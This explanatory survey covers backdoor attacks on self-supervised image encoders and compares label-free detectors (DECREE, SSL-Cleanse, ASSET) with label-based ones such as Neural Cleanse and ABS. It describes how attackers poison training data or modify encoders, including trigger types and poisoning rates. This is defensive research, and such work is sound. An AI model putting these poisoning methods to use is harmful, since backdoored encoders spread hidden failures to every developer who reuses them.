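# Detecting backdoors in self-supervised image encoders: DECREE, SSL-Cleanse and ASSET compared with label-based detectors

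## What is a backdoored encoder, and how is one made?

A backdoored encoder is a neural network for images that behaves normally unless an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it produces an output the attacker chose. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which other developers use to build classifiers and search tools. One compromised encoder can therefore pass the backdoor to many systems, even if their developers used only clean data. Research on backdoors began with ordinary classifiers, and most detectors from that work need class labels, which an encoder lacks. DECREE, SSL-Cleanse and ASSET, three detectors from 2023 and 2024, work without labels.

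### From images to embeddings

Developers train many such encoders by self-supervised learning (SSL), in which the training task comes from the data itself, without human labels. They do so in large part because labelling is expensive. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) cites an estimate of several million dollars for labelling ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Scraping unlabelled pictures from the web costs far less.

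The attacks described below mostly aim at contrastive learning, a form of SSL. The training program makes two altered copies of one image, for example by random cropping or blurring, and adjusts the encoder so that the embeddings of the two copies, or views, move closer together. SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, also pushes each view away from the views of every other image in the batch. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, in a batch of $N$ images and so $2N$ views, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, give the loss as

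$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z$ is a vector that a small extra network computes from the embedding, sim is cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way), and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when view $i$ is much more similar to its partner than to anything else in the batch.

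MoCo, from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), compares each view with a queue of embeddings that a second, slowly updated copy of the encoder produced from earlier batches. BYOL, from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), trains one network to predict what a slowly averaged copy of itself outputs for the other view, without pushing embeddings of different images apart. Masked autoencoding hides part of an image and trains an encoder and a decoder to restore the hidden part.

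A self-supervised encoder is trained without labels such as "truck", but it still tends to place pictures of the same kind of thing near one another in the embedding space, as Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, the paper that introduced DECREE. Encoders are worth reusing because of this clustering.

Developers commonly turn an encoder into a classifier in one of two ways. In a linear probe, a developer freezes the encoder, runs some labelled images through it and trains a simple classifier on the resulting embeddings. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching a standard network trained entirely with labels. Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images, but it needs a text encoder that shares the image encoder's embedding space. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet,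 provides both encoders. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of a truck", and the system picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. This method trains no separate classifier that a classifier scanner could inspect.

### What the backdoor does

In an example from Feng and colleagues, the attacker picks a truck image as the target and makes the encoder embed any image with a certain small patch close to that truck. The encoder still embeds a clean picture of a ship among other ships, but it embeds the same picture near the trucks once the patch is added.

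If a developer unaware of the backdoor downloads the encoder and trains a linear probe on clean, correctly labelled pictures, the probe correctly learns that this region of the embedding space means "truck". It therefore classifies the patched ship as a truck. The classifier has the backdoor even though the developer made no mistake with the data or the training, because the error is in the embeddings. Zero-shot classification fails similarly when the attacker chooses a caption as the target, because the patched ship's embedding is then closer to the caption for a truck than to the caption for a ship.

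Researchers measure such an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images that the downstream classifier assigns to the attacker's target class. The attacker also needs accuracy on clean images to stay about the same, or the developer will notice that something is wrong.

ASR describes an encoder and a classifier together, because the encoder has no classes of its own. If the later task has no truck class, the attack has no target class, but the trigger can still make the classifier less accurate. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues planted a backdoor in an encoder during training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and then built a classifier for the ten classes of the related CIFAR-10. The classifier was right on 55.7% of clean images and 20.5% of triggered ones. In such transfers,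 the classifier tended to assign triggered images to classes that resembled the original target.

Attacking an encoder also gives less control over the final prediction than attacking a labelled dataset. As Carlini and Terzis point out, an attacker who controls the labels can put the wrong one on an image, and the model is trained to predict it. Someone attacking an encoder can only try to steer an embedding and hope that a classifier trained later by somebody else assigns it the intended class.

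### Who plants it, and with what trigger

Attacks differ in how much the attacker controls. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker trains or modifies the encoder. In a poisoning-only attack, the attacker adds or alters some training data, and an unsuspecting developer trains the encoder.

BadEncoder is a training-controlled attack by Jia and colleagues. The attacker can be a dishonest provider or a third party who tampers with someone else's clean encoder and republishes it. The attacker adjusts the encoder so that triggered images get embeddings similar to those of a few reference images from the target class, while clean images keep roughly their original embeddings. The attack also worked on encoders released by Google and OpenAI. DRUPE, a later attack described in *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024), also keeps the embeddings of triggered images close in distribution to those of clean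 images, so that they don't form a separate cluster.

An attacker who can only poison the training data is weaker, but perhaps more realistic when the data come from the open web. The attacker posts images and waits for a scraper to pick them up, without knowing the network's design or training settings. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) give the example of SEER, a model trained on a billion public Instagram images. They are sure that nobody checked those images for tampering.

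Their own attack, SSL-Backdoor, puts a small visible patch on pictures of the target category, so that training links the patch to that category. CTRL, the attack of Li and colleagues, also alters pictures of the target category, but it adds a repeating pattern to the image's frequency components that people cannot see. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces CorruptEncoder, which places an object of the target category and a patch on an unrelated background, so that random cropping often leaves the object in one view and the patch in the other. It needs as few as three pictures of the target category, whereas SSL-Backdoor and CTRL used several hundred.

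Carlini and Terzis attack encoders trained on image-text pairs. They put a patch on assorted images and pair these with captions that describe the target class, so that training moves the embeddings of patched images towards those of the captions. The captions act much like false labels in supervised learning.

The other distinction is the type of trigger. A patch trigger covers a small area of the image, and a global trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. CTRL uses a global trigger, while the other attacks mostly used patches in their original tests. During training, random cropping can cut a patch out of a view, but a repeating pattern survives almost any crop. Li and colleagues ran a patch attack modelled on SSL-Backdoor against SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The ASR was 33.2% with the patch at random positions and 10.5% with it always in the lower right corner, the latter being about what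 guessing among ten classes would give. A detector that searches for small triggers may also miss a global one.

### Why a trigger takes hold without labels

Training without labels can still tie a trigger patch to trucks, because the attacker can recognise trucks and adds the patch only to images of them. This choice of images carries the same information as a label.

Saha and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder learns the patch easily because it looks nearly the same wherever it appears, while trucks vary in shape, colour and angle. Contrastive training rewards features that persist from one view to the other, as the patch does. Since the patch occurs only alongside the target category, they suggest, the encoder comes to treat it as a sign of that category, even in test images that contain the patch but no object from the category.

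Saha and colleagues tested this hypothesis on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding triggers to half the images of one category, about 650 pictures or 0.5% of the data. On triggered validation images, MoCo v2 encoders led to an average of 461 false assignments to the target class, compared with 23 for clean encoders. For BYOL the average was 1,442, compared with 15. For Jigsaw and RotNet, two older SSL methods that do not pull views together, the count stayed close to its clean level of just under 50. This gives the hypothesis only limited support, because the Jigsaw and RotNet encoders may have been too weak to pick up the association. Classifiers built on them were right on only about 20% of clean images, compared with 50 to 60% for the contrastive encoders. For masked autoencoders the count rose from 13 to 82, but Saha and colleagues could not tell whether this modest effect came from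 the method or from retraining the whole network for the final task.

Li and colleagues put the idea into algebra. Let $x$ be a clean image of the target class, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the image with the trigger added. Suppose that the embedding function $f$ mixes the two roughly in proportion, so that $f(x_*) = (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha f(r)$ for some weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Training raises the similarity between $x_*$ and a second view of it, which a plus sign marks. That similarity expands to

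$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

The first term corresponds to ordinary learning about trucks, and the second to learning to recognise the trigger. The last term brings the features of the trigger and the truck closer together, which Li and colleagues call entanglement. This term arises because the trigger and the truck appear in the same image. None of the terms uses a label.

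Their analysis also implies that the attack should work best at a moderate trigger strength, which one would not expect from supervised backdoors. A trigger that is too faint adds little to the embedding, while one that is too strong swamps the truck and weakens the link again. As they increased the trigger's strength, the ASR rose to about 100% and then fell back to zero, whereas for a supervised backdoor it rose and stayed high. The assumption of proportional mixing holds only approximately in real encoders, but the rise and fall is hard to explain if the trigger merely substitutes for a label.

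Findings conflict on whether it helps an attack to have the trigger in only one of the two views. Saha and colleagues tested whether SSL-Backdoor works because cropping sometimes produces this condition. When they forced it, false assignments dropped from 461 to 52, which counts against that explanation. Yet CorruptEncoder, which Zhang and colleagues built around views that separate the trigger from the object, outperforms SSL-Backdoor by a wide margin. The difference probably depends on what else the triggered view contains. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, that view could still show the target object, so the encoder could match the two views by the object and ignore the patch. In CorruptEncoder, the ideal triggered view contains no part of the object, so the patch is the only consistent thing left to match. Zhang and colleagues also found that the attack success rate falls when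 both crops come from neighbouring regions of the image, which fits their account, although the encoder then becomes less useful.

### How strong the attacks are

The figures below come from each attack's own authors.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Trigger | Share of data poisoned | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Modifies the encoder | Patch | Not applicable | 99% ASR (encoder from CIFAR-10, traffic-sign classifier) | Jia and colleagues |
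| SSL-Backdoor | Poisoning only | Patch | 0.5% | 1,442 of about 5,000 triggered images sent to the target (BYOL) | Saha and colleagues |
| CTRL | Poisoning only | Global | 1% | 85.3% ASR on CIFAR-10, 20.4% on ImageNet-100 (SimCLR) | Li and colleagues |
| CorruptEncoder | Poisoning only | Patch | 0.5% | Over 90% ASR with three reference images | Zhang and colleagues |
| Image-text attack | Poisoning only | Patch | 0.01% | About 50% ASR in zero-shot use | Carlini and Terzis |

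The attacks cannot be ranked from these results, because the datasets, training methods and measures all differ. Zhang and colleagues compared several of them on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and obtained an ASR of 5.5% for SSL-Backdoor, 28.8% for CTRL and 96.2% for CorruptEncoder. CorruptEncoder is their own attack, but their low figure for SSL-Backdoor agrees fairly well with the original counts for MoCo v2, where 461 images are about 9% of the validation set.

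CTRL's headline attack success rate of 99% or more applies to CIFAR-10, and reaching it in the tests with SimCLR took a much stronger trigger at test time than the one in the training images. On ImageNet-100, the rate was between 20% and 39%, depending on the training method. *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of over 98% for CTRL on ImageNet-100, which does not match the results Li and colleagues published.

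For the image-text attack, Carlini and Terzis needed about 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million to create a working backdoor. In a separate attack, they used just three pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, to make the model misclassify one particular image, which worked 40% of the time. Hou and colleagues confuse the two results and give the 0.0001% figure for the backdoor. Carlini and Terzis also found that the backdoor sometimes works in zero-shot use while a linear probe on the same encoder is unaffected, which they could not explain.

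Attacks have kept improving since the three detectors came out. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports an attack success rate above 50% from poisoning 0.2% of the images, and 93% or more on image-text models. *DSBA* (2026) proposes what its title calls a dynamic stealthy attack.

### Where a defender can look

A defender can examine the finished encoder or the images used to train it. DECREE and SSL-Cleanse both examine the encoder, searching for a small change to an image that would act as a trigger. For DECREE, Feng and colleagues assume that the defender has little or no access to the original training data and does not know the attack's target. For SSL-Cleanse, Zheng and colleagues likewise require only the encoder and a modest set of unlabelled images, which may come from outside the original training data.

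ASSET searches the training set for individual poisoned images, so that a developer can remove them before training the encoder that will be deployed. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the defender has the complete training data, knows the training algorithm, and has a small set of images known to be clean, which need no labels. Its SSL setting excludes image-text training such as CLIP's.

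This difference in access determines which attacks a defender could detect. A poisoning-only attack leaves traces in both the training images and the encoder trained on them. BadEncoder's attacker can instead start from a clean encoder and modify it afterwards, in which case even a perfect search of the original training images would find nothing.

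## How do label-based detectors work, and where do they need labels?

In work on classifiers, "label" can mean the annotation on a training image, such as "truck", or one of the classes the trained network can output. Some detectors need the annotations, some need the list of output classes, and several need both, but a downloaded encoder usually comes with neither.

Detectors also differ in whether they inspect a finished model, a training dataset or a single input (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*). Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD scan a finished classifier. Spectral Signatures and most of the other filters described below search the training data for poisoned images.

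### Searching for a trigger in every class

For each class, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign other images to that class, then checks whether any of these patterns is abnormally small. Researchers call this search trigger inversion. It takes a large change to make a clean classifier label images from every other class as trucks, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor with "truck" as its target.

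A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel position a value between 0 and 1. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ produces

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For a suspected target class $y_t$, Neural Cleanse solves

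$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda \, |m| \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $X$ is a set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier assigns the stamped image to $y_t$. $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the trigger replaces, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the trigger small. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the classifier still assigned more than 99% of the clean images to $y_t$ once they were stamped with the trigger.

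The label in this formula is $y_t$, one of the classifier's output classes. The formula does not use the annotations on the images in $X$, although Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has correctly labelled images for testing the model. An encoder has no output classes, so the search has no $y_t$ to target. The defender also needs the list of classes after the search, because they can judge a trigger abnormally small only by comparing it with the triggers for other classes.

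Neural Cleanse makes that comparison with an anomaly index. For a class whose trigger has size $s$,

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The median is the median of all the trigger sizes, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from it. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large triggers, which only show that a class is hard to reach. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) defines the index of the whole model as the index of its smallest trigger.

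### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier has ten classes and trigger inversion gives these trigger sizes, in pixels: 58, 62, 65, 66, 70, 71, 74, 78, 80 and 15. The median is 68. The distances from 68 are 10, 6, 3, 2, 2, 3, 6, 10, 12 and 53, and their median is 6.

The class with the 15-pixel trigger has an index of 53 / (1.4826 × 6), or about 6.0, so Neural Cleanse flags it as the likely target of a backdoor. The class with the 80-pixel trigger has an index of 12 / (1.4826 × 6), or about 1.3. Even if its trigger were 100 pixels, Neural Cleanse would not flag it, because only triggers smaller than the median count as signs of a backdoor.

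The median absolute deviation is useful here because one extreme value barely affects it. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the 15-pixel trigger would itself widen the spread and so lie only about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

The index also needs enough classes to compare. With two classes, both sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the sizes are. Xu and colleagues therefore list Neural Cleanse as unusable on classifiers with two classes. They also point out that it assumes a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every class to another one, so one class may not stand out from the rest.

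### How well the trigger search works on classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean classifiers stayed below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the target class. On a face classifier with 1,283 classes, it flagged the true target and 23 others. A normal distribution would put about 29 of 1,283 values that far below the median by chance, but the clean version of the classifier had none, so chance alone is a poor explanation. Wang and colleagues think the 23 classes really are easier to reach than the rest.

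Scanning those 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours because the search runs once per class. Wang and colleagues cut the time to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and completing only the promising ones.

Neural Cleanse did less well in later tests. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that on one type of network trained on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image and none whose trigger covered more than 6%. It also sometimes reconstructed a natural feature instead of the trigger. For a backdoor aimed at the class "airplane", 40% of the searches produced what looked like a wing. *ABS* presents a competing method, but the weakness with large triggers follows from Neural Cleanse's formula, which rewards small ones.

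### Stimulating single neurons

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) starts by testing individual neurons inside the classifier. Liu and colleagues assume that a backdoor works through at least one internal neuron that strongly raises the target class's score when its activation falls within a certain range. To test a neuron, ABS runs a clean image through the classifier, holds the other neurons in the same layer at their observed values, varies this neuron's activation, and records how each class's score changes. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, increasing a neuron's activation from its normal value of 20 to 70 raises the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2.

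ABS repeats the test on images of different classes, since a backdoor should work on nearly any image. For each neuron and class, it keeps the smallest rise in that class's score across the images, leaving out images that already belong to the class. It then ranks the neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest rises across classes. A neuron for an ordinary feature that several classes share tends to raise several scores, so its gap is small.

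ABS then reverse-engineers a trigger for each of the ten highest-ranked neurons. It searches for a small pattern that strongly activates the chosen neuron while leaving the others in its layer nearly unchanged. ABS uses 30% of the available images for this search and stamps the resulting trigger on the rest. The attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger (REASR) is the share of these stamped images that the model assigns to the target class.

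Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, with one image per class. REASR ranged from 77% to 100% for the backdoored models. The highest value for a clean model was 80%, on CIFAR-10, where the inverted trigger resembled a deer's antlers. Most deer in that dataset have antlers, and the clean classifier relied on them so heavily that it labelled other images as deer when an antler-like pattern was added.

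Because REASR varies this much between datasets, Liu and colleagues call a model backdoored if a suspect neuron's REASR is an outlier compared with those of 100 randomly chosen neurons. When they apply ABS, both Feng and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues instead use a fixed cut-off of 88%. That cut-off would have missed the backdoored model with a REASR of 77%, even though the clean model for the same task scored 5%.

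ABS needs at least one image of each class, and it needs class scores to find suspicious neurons and compute REASR. A defender could still stimulate an encoder's neurons, but would see only how the embedding changes. The defender would need another criterion to distinguish a shift towards an attacker's target from an ordinary one.

### Learning from thousands of models

Neural Cleanse and ABS both depend on an assumption about what a backdoor looks like. Xu and colleagues designed Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) to learn the difference between clean and backdoored models from examples. They train 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored classifiers for the same task as the suspect model, then train another network, the meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart.

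The backdoored example classifiers have to be varied because the defender does not know the attack. For each one, Xu and colleagues randomly choose the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the target class, and the share of training data to poison. They stamp the trigger on that share of the images and relabel them as the target class. The defender needs a clean labelled dataset only 2% as large as the original training set. Classifiers trained on so little data are inaccurate (39% on CIFAR-10, compared with 61% for the models under inspection), but they are good enough for learning what backdoors have in common.

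The meta-classifier receives the class scores that a model gives for ten query images, not the model's weights. For a model with ten classes, this makes 100 numbers. The queries start as random noise, and Xu and colleagues adjust them together with the meta-classifier to best separate the clean models from the backdoored ones.

Xu and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. MNTD's average AUC was above 97% across images, speech, text and electricity records. On CIFAR-10, it reached 92% for patch triggers and 95% for patterns blended over the whole image, compared with 54% and 57% for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse did much better on handwritten digits, with about 90% for both trigger types. Training on backdoored models matters, because a version of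 MNTD trained only on clean models was unreliable and sometimes did no better than guessing.

MNTD uses labels to train the example classifiers, false labels to plant the backdoors, and class scores as the input to the meta-classifier. A defender could in principle train example encoders instead and feed their embeddings to the meta-classifier. Feng and colleagues object that this would take too long, citing 48 hours to create one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning. At that rate, training 2,048 of them one after another would take about 11 years. However, Xu and colleagues also got good results with only 128 models of each kind, which weakens the objection because training 128 backdoored encoders would take 256 days.

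Embeddings are also harder to compare between models. In two classifiers for the same task, the third score refers to the same class, but the third number in an embedding generally means something different in each separately trained encoder. The meta-classifier would therefore need features that do not depend on the order or meaning of the individual numbers.

### Filtering the training data

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for poisoned images in a training set using the features that a network learns from that set. In their example, an attacker marks pictures of aeroplanes with a trigger and labels them "bird". Among the images labelled "bird", the marked aeroplanes form a small group with unusual features.

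The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data and takes each image's feature vector $R(x_i)$ from one of its later layers. For each class separately, the method subtracts the class average $\bar{R}$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the remaining vectors vary most, using singular value decomposition. Each image gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

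The defender removes the highest-scoring images from each class and retrains the classifier. The number removed per class is 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned images. If that maximum is 250 on CIFAR-10, the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. The defender accepts this loss because they don't know which class the attacker chose.

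Annotations serve two purposes here, training the feature extractor and sorting the images by class. Tran and colleagues' own theory indicates how much the sorting helps. Suppose that poisoned images make up a share $\varepsilon$ of a group, and that neither the clean nor the poisoned images vary by more than $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The method can then reliably separate the two if the distance between their averages satisfies

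$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

If 250 poisoned images make up 5% of one class, the right-hand side is $120\sigma^2$. In a pool of ten such classes, they make up 0.5%, and the right-hand side rises to $1{,}200\sigma^2$. The variance $\sigma^2$ also grows, because the pool contains ships and frogs as well as birds. This makes the condition much harder to meet, though the method may still work on a mixed pool because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which covers models of program code, still describe the method as processing one class at a time.

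The feature extractor need not depend on labels. Tran and colleagues say the features could come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, although their experiments used classifiers. The method seems to need some learned representation, since it failed on raw pixels. They suggest that a classifier makes the trigger stand out because the trigger alone is enough to predict the false label. This explanation does not directly apply to SSL-Backdoor or CTRL, whose poisoned images actually show the target category.

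SPECTRE, Activation Clustering and Beatrix also filter images using learned features. Pan and colleagues describe SPECTRE as another method based on singular value decomposition. Like Spectral Signatures, it removes a fixed number of images, so the defender has to estimate how many are poisoned. SPECTRE also needs some clean images. Activation Clustering looks for poisoned images by examining the activations of a network's intermediate layers. Xu and colleagues note that it needs the training data and access to the inside of the model, but no separate clean data. Beatrix compares suspect images with a clean set using Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together. All three methods usually extract features with a classifier trained on the suspect data, but Pan and colleagues point out that an encoder trained without labels can take its place.

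STRIP tests one input at a time. Liu and colleagues explain that it disturbs the image heavily and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. The prediction usually changes for a normal image, but an image with a trigger tends to stay in the target class because the trigger survives the disturbance. STRIP needs the classifier's predictions but not the image's true class.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) looks for images with an unusually low loss early in training, because a network may learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. In a classifier, the loss measures the gap between the prediction and the label, so every image needs a label. In self-supervised training, the loss measures how well the encoder performs a different task, such as matching two views of the same image, and poisoned images may not necessarily have an unusually low loss.

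Confusion training depends on labels most directly. The defender gives random labels to a set of clean images and trains a classifier on a weighted mix of these and the suspect data. The random labels keep the classifier from learning what each class normally looks like, but they leave the link between the trigger and its target class intact. The defender therefore suspects images whose given labels the classifier still predicts consistently. According to Pan and colleagues, the method needs at least 2,000 labelled clean images and careful tuning of the mix. They also found that it fails when the trigger is closely entangled with the natural features of the target class, because the random labels then disrupt both.

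### What remains without labels

Pan and colleagues think all these data filters except confusion training could work on unlabelled data with some modification. They do not assess the three model scanners, so the scanners' entries in the last column of the table are based on how each method works.

| Method | Object inspected | Where the label enters | What is left without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
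| Neural Cleanse | Classifier | Target class in the search; comparison between classes | Trigger search with no target |
| ABS | Classifier | Class scores; one image per class | Neuron stimulation with no class score to watch |
| MNTD | Classifier | Training the example models; class scores as input | The same plan with encoders, at high cost |
| Spectral Signatures | Training data | Training the feature extractor; sorting by class | Outlier scores over one mixed pool |
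| SPECTRE | Training data | Training the feature extractor | Outlier search on an encoder's embeddings |
| Activation Clustering | Training data | Training the feature extractor | Search on an encoder's activations |
| Beatrix | Training data | Training the feature extractor | Feature-pair statistics from an encoder |
| STRIP | Single input | Predicted class before and after disturbance | Change in the embedding after disturbance |
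| ABL | Training data | Classification loss | Early loss on the self-supervised task |
| Confusion training | Training data | Random labels on clean images; given labels on suspect ones | Nothing usable |

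## What happens when label-based detectors are applied to encoders anyway?

A defender who has only an encoder can supply the missing classes by training a classifier on it, then scan that classifier with Neural Cleanse or ABS. In published tests, this caught backdoors only when the classifier's task included the attacker's target class, and even then it missed some. Most filters for poisoned training images can also run on a self-supervised encoder's embeddings, but in these tests they missed most of the poisoned images.

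### Scanning a classifier built on the encoder

Feng and colleagues tried the workaround on a backdoored encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The attack target was a picture of the digit "one" from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. They trained three classifiers on the encoder: one for the digits in SVHN, one for the ten kinds of animals and vehicles in STL-10, and one for the 43 kinds of traffic signs in GTSRB. With the digit classifier, the trigger worked on every image they tried.

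Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on two poisoning-only attacks: SSL-Backdoor, which uses a visible patch, and CTRL, which uses a faint global pattern. Their encoders were also trained on CIFAR-10, and the target class was "airplane". Both tests count a classifier as backdoored if its Neural Cleanse index is above 2 or the success rate of ABS's reconstructed trigger (REASR) is above 0.88.

| Attack | Classifier's task | Target class in the task? | Neural Cleanse index | ABS REASR |
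|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target image of the digit "one" | SVHN | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| | STL-10 | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| | STL-10 | Yes | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| | GTSRB | No | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| | STL-10 | Yes | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | No | 1.16 | 0.37 |

Both scanners detected the backdoor in the first encoder through the digit classifier but not through the other two. They never detected CTRL, and they detected SSL-Backdoor only when the classifier used the encoder's own training classes, by margins of 0.05 and 0.01.

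The target class matters because both scanners look for a class that a small change can reach unusually easily. In the digit classifier, the embeddings of triggered images are close to those of real pictures of the digit "one", so the classifier confidently gives them that label. The STL-10 classifier has no class for digits, but it still has to assign triggered images to one of its classes. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found that when the encoder and the classifier used different datasets, most triggered images ended up in a single wrong class. In principle, a trigger search could find that class. The low scores suggest that it is not much easier to reach than the others, perhaps because there are no training images near the triggered embeddings to make the classifier confident there.

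Label-based detectors can miss a backdoor even when the task includes the target class. STL-10 includes aeroplanes, yet both scanners missed SSL-Backdoor there by a wide margin. Zheng and colleagues give no attack success rate for that classifier, so the backdoor may have been weaker on STL-10 images.

The detection of SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10 also looks fragile. When Li and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in SimCLR encoders and built CIFAR-10 classifiers on them, the average Neural Cleanse index was 1.09, compared with 4.57 for a patch backdoor in classifiers trained with labels. They attribute the difference to the heavy image alterations in contrastive training, which make it hard to reconstruct a stable trigger. For a global trigger like CTRL's, the averages were 0.72 with contrastive training and 1.47 with labels. Neural Cleanse therefore has trouble with global triggers even in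 classifiers trained with labels, so the training method explains only part of its failure on CTRL.

A negative scan doesn't mean the encoder is safe to use for the scanned task. The trigger can still make the classifier much less accurate. In one of Li and colleagues' tests with different datasets for the encoder and the classifier, it reduced accuracy by 44.3 percentage points.

A defender who doesn't know the target would have to try many tasks. Each task needs its own labelled dataset, which may be private, and its own classifier. Feng and colleagues spent 15 to 60 minutes training each classifier and 3 to 16 minutes on each scan.

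Zero-shot classification leaves no trained classifier to scan, so Feng and colleagues consider existing scanners inapplicable. A defender could perhaps write a list of captions and treat an image's similarity to each caption as a class score, but would then have to guess a caption close to the attacker's target, which is the same difficulty as choosing the right downstream task.

STRIP can also run on a classifier built on the encoder. It tests one input at a time by perturbing it and checking how the prediction responds. Li and colleagues tried this with a global trigger and a SimCLR encoder. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, STRIP caught 1.1% of triggered ones, about as many as random flagging would catch.

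### Filtering unlabelled training images

A developer with access to the training images can try the data filters instead. Pan and colleagues adapted five of them to unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and an encoder trained with SimCLR:

- For Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, they replaced the feature extractor trained with labels by a self-supervised one.
- For Beatrix and Activation Clustering, which normally handle one class at a time, they processed all the images together.
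- For anti-backdoor learning (ABL), they replaced the classification loss with the loss of the self-supervised task.

They left out confusion training and STRIP because both depend on label information, although their own overview lists STRIP as adaptable to unlabelled data.

The table gives each filter's true positive rate (TPR), the share of poisoned images it flags, and false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean images it flags. The second column shows the same filters' average performance against seven attacks on labelled CIFAR-10. The attacks on unlabelled data used a checkerboard patch, a coloured square and CTRL's global trigger.

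| Filter | Average TPR with labels | TPR, checkerboard | TPR, coloured square | TPR, CTRL | Average TPR without labels | Average FPR without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 51.9% | 0.08% | 0.44% | 1.20% | 0.57% | 5.75% |
| SPECTRE | 68.2% | 0.64% | 2.36% | 0.40% | 1.13% | 5.71% |
| ABL | 60.4% | 5.76% | 6.24% | 20.2% | 10.7% | 5.49% |
| Activation Clustering | 48.9% | 6.72% | 9.88% | 36.8% | 17.8% | 26.1% |
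| Beatrix | 70.4% | 0.88% | 2.76% | 73.4% | 25.7% | 6.13% |

Pan and colleagues report an average of 0.64% for SPECTRE, but its three results average 1.13%. They also give the share of poisoned images in the two patch attacks as 0.5% in one place and 5% in another. The false positive rates are consistent with 5%, which is 2,500 of 50,000 images, or half of one CIFAR-10 class.

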